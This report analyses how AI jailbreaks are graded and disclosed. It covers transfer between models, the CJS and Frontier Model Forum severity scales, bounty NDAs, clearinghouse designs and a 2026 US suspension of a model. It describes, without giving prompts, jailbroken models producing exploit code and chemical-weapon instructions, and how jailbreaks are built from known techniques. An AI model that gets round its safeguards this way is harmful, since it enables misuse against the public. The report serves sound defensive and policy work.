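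A jailbreak can work on models from companies that share no code, whereas a flaw in one company's software rarely exists in a competitor's product unless both use the same component or protocol. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, from September 2026, features a researcher who found jailbreaks on small open-weight models that transferred directly to the most advanced systems. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak on a private copy of an open-weight model, where no developer can see the attempts, and try it on a hosted model only when it is ready.

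A jailbreak that works on one model won't necessarily work on another, as the gap between the four models FAR.AI tested shows. But a jailbreak that works on only some models is still useful to attackers, because they can take a refused request to a competitor's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's account of the test, concludes that the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest advanced models attackers can reach.

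A jailbreak that transfers between models should be disclosed like the old DNS weakness, to every affected developer at the same time. The finder can check for transfer by trying the jailbreak on other public models, if those developers' terms allow it. If it works on three, the embargo has to last until the slowest of the three has a fix, since publishing after the first fix would expose the other two.

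### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only those. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was minor.

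Other organisations define "universal" differently. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. By that definition, it found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It built them by combining about 60 known techniques, so many are probably similar, and a developer might stop dozens with one good defence. The counts show how easy the jailbreaks were to find, but they are a poor measure of how much repair work is left.

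Whether a jailbreak is narrow or universal affects which tier should receive information about it, because a narrow one usually concerns one developer and one kind of misuse. A universal jailbreak is useful to many different attackers, and a testing institute that checks only cyber requests could miss that it also works on biology requests.

### The jailbreak and the exploit it produces

Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a model, and the model then finds the router flaw from the earlier example and writes an exploit for it. The AI developer needs only the details of the jailbreak, while the router manufacturer needs only those of the flaw and the exploit.

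The two also differ in how long they take to fix. The AI developer may block the jailbreak within days, while the router stays vulnerable for months and another model, or a person, can find the same flaw. The researcher should therefore report them separately, with coordinated disclosure for the software flaw. If a rival AI developer receives the jailbreak, its copy should leave out the router exploit, since the developer can test its safeguards on something harmless.

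Anthropic's policy for flaws that its own staff find with Claude shows how short disclosure deadlines for software flaws may become. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch, unless there is a compelling security reason to do otherwise. In May the company had described a 90-day limit. The policy does not generally cover reports from outsiders, so a researcher who tells Anthropic about a jailbreak shouldn't assume that the company will also tell the manufacturer about the router flaw.

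### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software vendors have long used a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. AI developers had nothing similar in June 2026, when the dispute over Fable 5 centered on how serious one jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing.

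CJS has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. A grader reaches a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
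- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to go from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

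Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both concern expertise, but capability gain is about knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill at prompting. A jailbreak that only a very patient prompter can use might still give that person abilities no other tool offers.

The grader adds the four scores and uses Anthropic's table to convert the sum into a provisional level. The cut-offs may change while the scale is a draft, so grading a real case requires the current version of the table. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the published examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

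Two rules modify the addition. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. A grader may also raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include output that is dangerous by itself, the lack of a quick fix, and other open jailbreaks that make the total risk much worse in combination with this one.

The right to raise a level is needed because adding up the scores can mislead. A jailbreak that gives experts a severe new ability but is narrow, laborious and secret could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0. Another that is slightly useful, slightly broad, fairly hard to use and fairly hard to find could score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Both start at the same level, but most governments would want to hear only about the first.

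### Log4Shell, before and after

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j software that an Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. In three related hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model and it finds the flaw.

Two of them are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell. Capability gain is therefore well above zero, and the jailbreak gets a more serious level. If the technique could find only this one flaw, it would still score 0 for breadth. The grader could then raise the level, because the listed reasons for doing so include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

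The third example is set in the present. The model does the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the result is CJS-0. This is consistent with the rule against lowering a level, because that rule limits a grader's discretion within one assessment, and a later assessment starts again from the tools available on its date.

A grade can therefore go out of date quickly. Log4Shell became public in December 2021, so a grade given at the start of that month would have been too high by the end of it, even though many machines were still unpatched. Anyone who passes on a CJS level should include the date and the tools the grader compared.

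The examples also suggest that a jailbreak can be graded too low because its finder was careful. A responsible researcher may demonstrate it on an old flaw because that flaw is harmless. If the grader scores only that demonstration, the capability gain is zero, and a broad, powerful technique is graded CJS-0. Before assigning that grade, the grader should try the technique on a harder task in a closed environment.

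### How well the scale holds up

Comparing what a jailbreak enables with what existing tools can do is sensible, because blocking a task any scanner can perform mostly inconveniences defenders. After the Amazon report, Anthropic gave the same task to less capable models. At least eight, including the small Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. This is good evidence that the jailbreak added little capability in that case, though such a comparison is fair only if the weaker models get no extra hints about where to look.

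The comparison can let one developer's weak safeguards make its competitors' failures look less serious. If Grok can do something after a $58 jailbreak, a grader might count that ability as already available and give a low score to a jailbreak of a better-protected model. And if one technique works on two equally capable models, each developer could cite the other's model as the existing tool. Graders can avoid these problems by comparing the jailbroken model with what other models do without a jailbreak, and by grading a technique that transfers as if every affected model had failed at once.

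Capability gain is also hard to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) reports that nine cybersecurity experts varied widely in how confident they were when estimating how much AI would help attackers, in two rounds with a discussion in between. A one-point disagreement moves the total slightly on most axes, but a disagreement between 0 and 1 on capability gain determines whether the jailbreak gets a score at all.

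That matters more because developers grade themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise models that withstood outside testing. They also say that a jailbreak one company rates as most severe might barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could gain from a larger role for outsiders, but company documents support the complaint. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for jailbreaks according to an internal rubric applied at the company's "sole criteria and discretion". The ban on lowering a CJS level helps only a little, because a developer that wants a low result can start with low axis scores.

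Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the case in published statistics. This remedy would take little effort and would work with the current CJS scale.

Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak can be trivial in a shop's chatbot and dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers. CVSS has a similar weakness, since it describes severity in the abstract and ignores whether attackers are using a flaw. CISA has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that considers such circumstances. A CJS level should likewise come with a note on what the affected model can reach and whether anyone is misusing it now. The newsletter also proposes moving ownership of the scale from the developers to a neutral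 body, and calls a scoring project at OWASP, a software security foundation, "the most natural home". The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the argument for neutral ownership doesn't depend on which body owns the scale.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

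| | Anthropic's draft CJS scale | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large boost to experts | 3: about what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Broadest jailbreaks | Work on many distinct tasks | Work on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
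| Special role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Giving capability gain a floor and a ceiling deals with the problem of equal sums. But the Forum's top score depends on comparing a jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards, which only the developer or a testing institute with special access can do. An outside expert hearing an appeal would need the same access. The Forum also stresses that a case scored zero may still be harmful, and that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

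Unlike these two scales, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, counts how many companies a jailbreak affects. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25 percent of the score on the share of vendors affected, 15 percent on the share of models, 30 percent on the range of subjects and 30 percent on how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that scores 0.8 on both subjects and danger gets 5.5 out of 10 if it works on one of six vendors and three of fifteen models, and 8.5 if it works on all six vendors and twelve of the models. This score is more useful than a CJS level for deciding whom to notify, but it doesn't measure whether the output gives an attacker anything new.

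### Grading jailbreaks outside cyber

CJS and the Forum's framework cover only cyber risk, but a universal jailbreak may also unlock help with biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers draw on BioTIER, an existing standard, when writing a biology rubric. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes 0DIN's existing scoring modules for chemical and biological threats, each of which gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content a model produced. Such a score is easy to compute consistently, but a long, confident answer can be wrong, and only a specialist can tell whether it would help someone build a weapon.

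Copying the moving baseline into biology would be a mistake. When every scanner can find Log4Shell, defenders can find it too, and they can patch it. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), says more generally that an advanced cyber capability today may be common defensive practice later. Dangerous knowledge about a pathogen doesn't become safer because a second model also reveals it, and people can't be patched the way software can. A biological scale could still record whether the information is new, but scoring should continue even if it isn't.

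### From severity to tiers

The table below shows how a developer and its partners might turn CJS levels into tiers. It is not part of any published scale. Each row adds to the one above, and every recipient may use the material only for testing and defence.

| Level | Who hears before a fix | What they get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | The affected developer | The full report | Whatever the finder wishes, once someone else has checked the grade |
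| CJS-1 | The affected developer | The full report | A general description after the fix |
| CJS-2 | Other developers whose models it works on | The technique, without harmful output | A general description after the last of them has a fix |
| CJS-3 | A state testing institute; the national cyber agency | For the institute, enough to reproduce it; for the agency, the level, the affected models and the kind of harm | The same |
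| CJS-4 | Close allies' cyber agencies; operators at particular risk | Protective steps and signs of attack, without the technique | An immediate warning if attackers are using it, again without the technique |

More people hear about a severe jailbreak than a minor one, but most of the additional recipients get less detail. An electricity company, for example, can't repair a model, so telling it the technique would only create another way for the technique to leak.

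A confidential jailbreak scores 0 on discoverability, which may put it in a lower row with looser handling. If it leaks, it gets the full score on that axis and may rise a level or more. A holder should therefore calculate both the jailbreak's current level, which shows how urgent the fix is, and the level it would have if it were public, which should determine how carefully recipients must guard the technique.

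Each level also applies only to a particular model. A technique that is CJS-1 on one developer's model could be CJS-3 on a rival's more capable one, so the first developer should warn the rival even at a low level and let it grade the technique itself. If an open-weight model is affected, there may be no fix, in which case hosts and organisations that run the model themselves should get protective advice straight away, at any level above 0.

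Keeping a jailbreak secret is less useful when similar ones are cheap to find, just as keeping a software flaw secret is less useful when others are likely to rediscover it. If a $58 search finds a similar jailbreak, attackers probably have one already, and the holder gains little by withholding the jailbreak from other defenders. Secrecy is more valuable when a $14,200 search found no jailbreaks for the model, and the holder should then be slower to add each recipient.

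## Sharing jailbreaks between AI developers

Suppose a researcher outside the AI companies finds a universal jailbreak that makes models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explain how to produce biological weapons. All four companies need to know about it, since attackers can switch models. In 2026 the researcher would have to find a separate way to report it to each company, and might fail with two of them.

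### Where the report stops

The researcher could apply to join a bounty programme at Anthropic, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to a model and to the harmful biology questions Anthropic uses for grading. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one the company has already fixed. OpenAI runs a similar programme, with an NDA that covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

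Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that neither agreement clearly allows a participant to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. A researcher who signs with Anthropic may therefore be unable to warn OpenAI. Anthropic could warn OpenAI itself, since its terms let it share or publish whatever participants submit, but the terms don't require it to. A researcher who wants all four companies to know should get written permission to tell the others before signing any agreement.

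Anthropic takes a more open position on ordinary security flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone who finds a flaw that affects several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. But the policy covers websites and other technical systems, and excludes harmful answers from models. Anthropic takes jailbreak reports by email instead, and it is unclear whether the promise or the policy's protection from legal action extends to them.

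Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form that anyone can use to submit universal jailbreaks about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem in Anthropic's case when they write that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researcher in this example could use the form, but someone with a chemical-weapons jailbreak would have to rely on email.

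Google thinks disclosure programmes are unsuited to jailbreaks because it expects fixes to take a long time. It relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a legal form that warns users that Google may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer and have no place to describe the method that produced it. Google has a point about bounties, since paying for each of several hundred variants would reward volume. But slow fixes don't justify turning away detailed reports, because Google's engineers can't start work on a class of jailbreaks they haven't heard of.

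SpaceXAI takes reports about its models through a safety email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This is one case, told by the person who sent the report. Still, a researcher who hears nothing more can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem, dismissed it or never read the message.

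Jailbreaks are no easier to report to the rest of the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Jailbreaking was in scope in 27 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The 27 percent must refer to a smaller group of companies, since only 18 percent of the 264 mentioned AI security.

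### Why developers keep findings to themselves

A researcher who publishes a jailbreak before it is fixed gives it to attackers, and NDAs guard against this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that purpose but object to agreements that continue after the fix. They propose that NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or an agreed period has passed. The agreements would also have exceptions for disclosure to governments and other affected developers.

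Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from answering reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid recording its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave reports unacknowledged. As evidence that liability worries developers, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. The testimony doesn't show that any company ignores reports for this reason, and outsiders couldn't tell such a company from one whose safety team is understaffed.

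Even a developer that responds to a report can dismiss it by rating the jailbreak as low severity, because the developer assesses its own failures and the NDA keeps anyone else from seeing the evidence. Despite its many contacts at developers, FAR.AI finds that they listen but dispute severity and set their own timetables for fixes.

Some finders respond by avoiding the programmes. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that the NDA would silence participants and leave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. Others post their jailbreaks on social media. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

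Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can work without these restrictions. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic has also listed the harms that Fable 5's safeguards are and are not meant to prevent, which helps finders tell a safeguard failure from an answer the company allows. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber risks.

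Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the cyber programme followed the American order that suspended Fable 5. The lasting danger of a published weapon design is a better reason to be stricter about biology. It justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but not stopping a researcher from telling OpenAI which technique produced them.

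### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Once a report has reached one developer, it may reach others through the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so three of the four companies in the example belong and SpaceXAI does not. All the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

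- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and details of who may be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

The Forum had already tried the idea on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies.

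The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the only nine ways recipients may use the information. They include testing models, strengthening safeguards, detecting attacks, training models to close known safety gaps and repairing the recipient's own systems. The list is more specific than anything the American or European clearinghouses have published about permitted use. It would seem to forbid a member from using a rival's jailbreak in a sales pitch. Keeping safety training separate from ordinary product development would be harder, because the same engineers may do both.

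In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. Its *Progress Update* also credits the members' information-sharing agreement with helping to produce guidance and test data on requests that could have a harmless or dangerous purpose. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it doesn't explain how.

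Members have also shared information about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed this in April 2026, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation is easier for rivals to discuss than jailbreaks, because copying costs every member money and reporting an attempt isn't embarrassing, while a company that shares a jailbreak of its own model admits a weakness to its competitors.

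### What outsiders can't check

The Forum has not published how many jailbreaks its members have shared, which members shared them, or how long they waited to do so. The agreement is voluntary, so a member could share nothing for a year without breaking it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* called the details of the agreement's use unclear. The Forum has since said that sharing took place and led to concrete improvements, but it gave no example or figure that could be used to check this.

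In FAR.AI's July test, which offers a partial outside check, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against publicly documented techniques that models from two other Forum members withstood. Google could have learned of these techniques without the Forum's help. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers already use all the defences needed to meet the minimum standard that FAR.AI published with its results. Either other members hadn't shared their defences, or Google hadn't yet built them into that model. In both cases, advice on how to stop jailbreaks would have helped more than a longer list of them.

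In February the Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists three updates, the latest from May 2026, and none names an outside company that has joined. In June the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, urged American legislators to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, so the Forum evidently still saw legal uncertainty as an obstacle fifteen months after the signing.

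The main public development since then is the Forum's draft jailbreak rating framework. With a common scale, members could agree, for example, to tell each other about any critical jailbreak within two days of learning of it. The Forum could report how often members met that deadline, and would not have to reveal any jailbreaks to do so.

### FLARE-AI

A researcher can also try to reach every developer directly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that turns one submission into reports for many recipients. Before building it, the team compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and CISA, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

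The 12 systems had little in common. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and they asked between 7 and 53 questions. Most asked for the name of the model but not its version or how the user accessed it, although a developer needs both to reproduce a fault. Only two asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which largely determines how urgent it is. Google's programme accepted reports in three of its four categories of prompt attack and directed reports of harmful content elsewhere.

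Eight systems had some coordination with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both. Developers may share more than the study found, because exchanges through the Forum are confidential and its first report on them came months after the interviews. But the researchers in the study had to fill in several overlapping forms themselves, so in practice they could not count on one developer to warn another.

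FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. It directs cases involving such images to the proper authorities, because they may be illegal to possess even as evidence. The finder then answers only the relevant questions, with six required answers and up to 30 in all. The finder can download the finished report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, databases and government bodies, and the tool keeps no copy. If CERT/CC is one of the recipients, its staff can open a case and bring in the affected companies, as they do for software.

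The convenience is risky for jailbreaks, because a report may itself be a working exploit and some recipients get theirs by ordinary email. The researcher in the example should send the full technique only to the affected developers and CERT/CC, and wait until the flaw is fixed before reporting it to public databases. Longpre and colleagues also warn that large companies will find it easier to process the machine-readable reports than small companies will. Participants in the study tested early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws, which improved its questions, but no one has yet measured whether it gets flaws fixed faster, which depends on developers reading the reports.

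### Three ways to organise the exchange

Developers can share jailbreaks one-to-one, through a members-only repository, or through an independent clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round and grade them on a common scale. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and later credit and pay the finder. It would also publish how often each model fails and how long its developer takes to fix the failures. Participating developers would fund the bounties, and the clearinghouse, unlike Gold Eagle, would not belong to a government.

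| | Exchange in pairs | Members' repository | Independent clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | A company that gives nothing soon gets nothing | Members can take without giving unless the rules prevent it | Outside finders supply reports, but companies may leave others to pay |
| Competition law | Two rivals talk with nobody watching | A written scope and lawyers limit what rivals discuss | The operator can warn one company without naming another |
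| Liability | A rival's message shows what the recipient knew | Access logs show what each member had seen | The operator keeps a dated record of every warning |
| Smaller and foreign developers | They need contacts and something to trade | They depend on members to admit them | They can get warnings about their own models, where the law allows |
| Theft | A thief gets what one pair has exchanged | A thief gets the whole collection | A thief gets every open report, including those without a fix |

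Sharing jailbreaks through two-company agreements works best among a few developers that already know each other. Four developers need six agreements to cover every pair, and ten need 45. A small developer that finds few jailbreaks has little to trade for other companies' findings, although its customers may need the warnings most.

Requiring members to submit jailbreaks to a shared repository wouldn't fully solve free-riding, because a company could meet its quota with variations on a single technique. The operator should count distinct techniques instead, and give some credit for defences, which FAR.AI's results suggest are scarcer than jailbreaks.

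Competition law is less of a problem for sharing jailbreaks than for sharing some other information that Forum members exchange. Telling a rival how to stop an attack reveals little about a developer's prices or products, whereas a warning about a dangerous capability may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Members take a bigger legal risk if they also agree on when to release their models or which customers to refuse. They don't need to discuss either subject to use a clearinghouse that only passes on reports.

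A dated record of each warning could make companies reluctant to join. The Forum similarly argues that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to new reporting duties. But the record would also make ignoring a warning harder to defend in court. At present, a developer that ignores an email leaves little evidence, whereas a clearinghouse could show that the company received the technique on 3 March and did nothing until June. Lawmakers could encourage companies to join by shielding only those that act promptly from liability.

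Foreign developers are the hardest case. American companies that accuse Chinese ones of copying their models will be reluctant to help them, and export controls may limit what they can send. A Chinese developer may also have to report the technique to its government. But if the developer is told nothing, attackers can keep using the jailbreak on its model, which they can often download. A clearinghouse could send such a developer a general description of the weakness and a set of harmless test requests, and withhold the technique. This would narrow the developer's search, though finding the problem would take longer than if it had the technique.

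Over time, a repository of jailbreaks also becomes more dangerous than a store of software flaws. An operator can delete the details of a software flaw once most users have installed the patch, but a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on competitors' models and on downloaded copies. Developers also want to keep old jailbreaks to train new safeguards, so the collection keeps growing. The earlier comparison between one store and a hundred separate releases is therefore even more important for jailbreaks. A repository should leave out weapon instructions, since developers can usually build safeguards without them.

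The designs can work together. A clearinghouse suits reports from outsiders, who have no other way to reach everyone, and it can close each file after the embargo. The Forum's repository better suits defences and training data that members would not give to a stranger. Pairs of companies can still phone each other in an emergency. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among AI security measures, but only sixth in value for money. Building a light clearinghouse on top of CERT/CC would cost less than starting a new institution.

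### One jailbreak, four developers

The table applies such a clearinghouse to the earlier example of the universal biology jailbreak. The jailbreak affects four developers, A, B, C and D, of which only D is outside the Forum. All four have signed the clearinghouse's standard terms in advance. These terms allow them to use a report only to test and protect their own models, forbid them to pass it on, and require them to report a suspected leak within 24 hours. The dates are illustrative, and the table leaves out any warning to governments.

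| Day | Who is told | What they are told |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The clearinghouse | The technique and the affected models, without the weapon instructions |
| 2 | A, B, C and D, at the same hour | The technique, the affected versions of their own model, and harmless requests for testing |
| 5 | B and C | A's fix, with training examples, under the Forum's agreement |
| 5 | D | A written description of A's fix, which the clearinghouse sends with A's permission |
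| 12 | C | That a reworded version of the jailbreak still gets past its first fix |
| 16 | D | That the other three have working fixes and a public notice will follow on day 30 |
| 30 | The public | The general type of jailbreak, when each developer fixed it, and who found it; no prompts |

On day 2 the clearinghouse asks each affected developer whether it agrees to be named to the others, without telling it who they are. A, B and C agree, so A can send its examples straight to B and C. D refuses because it is about to sign a large customer and fears that the news will spread.

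Suppose A has a working fix on day 5, B on day 9, C on day 15 and D on day 23. An attacker who can switch models can use the jailbreak until day 23. Fixing D's model a week sooner would end that access a week sooner, while fixing A's two days sooner would make no difference. The clearinghouse should therefore put most of its effort into helping the slowest developer. A is understandably cautious about sharing its training examples, since D has not signed the Forum's terms on intellectual property, but this caution delays the fix that matters most. A could lend D an engineer for two days, or let the clearinghouse test D's new safeguard against the examples without giving D the examples themselves.

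If D still has no fix on day 30, the clearinghouse could allow one extension of 14 days. If there is still no fix after that, it could announce that D's model has an unresolved severe jailbreak, without describing the technique. Some attackers would then search D's model for the jailbreak, but customers could restrict their own use of the model, and D would have a strong reason to finish the fix. If the clearinghouse stayed silent, D could delay indefinitely.

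Without the clearinghouse, a researcher who approached the companies in turn and waited 14 days for each one's permission to tell the next would reach the fourth on day 42. If the first company refused permission, the other three might never hear from the researcher. A could still warn B and C through the Forum, but D would have to find the jailbreak itself or learn of it when someone used it.

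## Sharing jailbreaks with governments and between governments

A government that learns of a jailbreak can order the developer to take the model offline, which no rival company can do. The United States did this to Anthropic in June 2026, three days after the company released its most powerful public model. The order cut off access for America's allies as well as its adversaries.

### The suspension of Fable 5, day by day

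On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. The two share one model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

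On 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safety controls. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* treats this post as background to the order, but Anthropic later traced the order to a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one.

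Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Neither Axios nor Anthropic mentions Amazon warning Anthropic first.

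The rest happened on Friday 12 June, in Washington time:

- In the early hours of the working day, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them.
- At 1 p.m. the government phoned to give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". An Anthropic source says that the caller gave no further details.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, again without specifics.
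- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for all users, including Americans.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The list covered major American firms and government agencies, and their foreign employees and Anthropic's were also allowed to use the model.

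The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning worldwide the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Mythos 5 stayed with the approved American organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Those organisations had regained Mythos 5, the less restricted model, five days before foreign users regained Fable 5, the public one.

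### What the parties dispute

| Question | Officials and other sources, in Axios | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak reach? | Parts of Mythos that threaten national security | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do | Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the response "way out of line" with it |
| How did officials hear of it? | Amazon called them | They "became aware" of Amazon's report | Amazon says governments often seek its advice and won't discuss details |
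| Could Anthropic have avoided the order? | Yes, by fixing the problem or pausing access when officials raised it | It had 90 minutes and no explanation of the threat | No independent record of the calls is public |

SiliconANGLE credited the discovery to a British team, but Anthropic's own account names Amazon's researchers.

The first row of the table matters most, and there the two sides were partly using different criteria. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while officials seem to have judged it by how powerful the model behind the safeguards was, since one told Axios that other companies' models were no threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On that view, any way past the safeguards is alarming, even if it has produced only harmless work so far.

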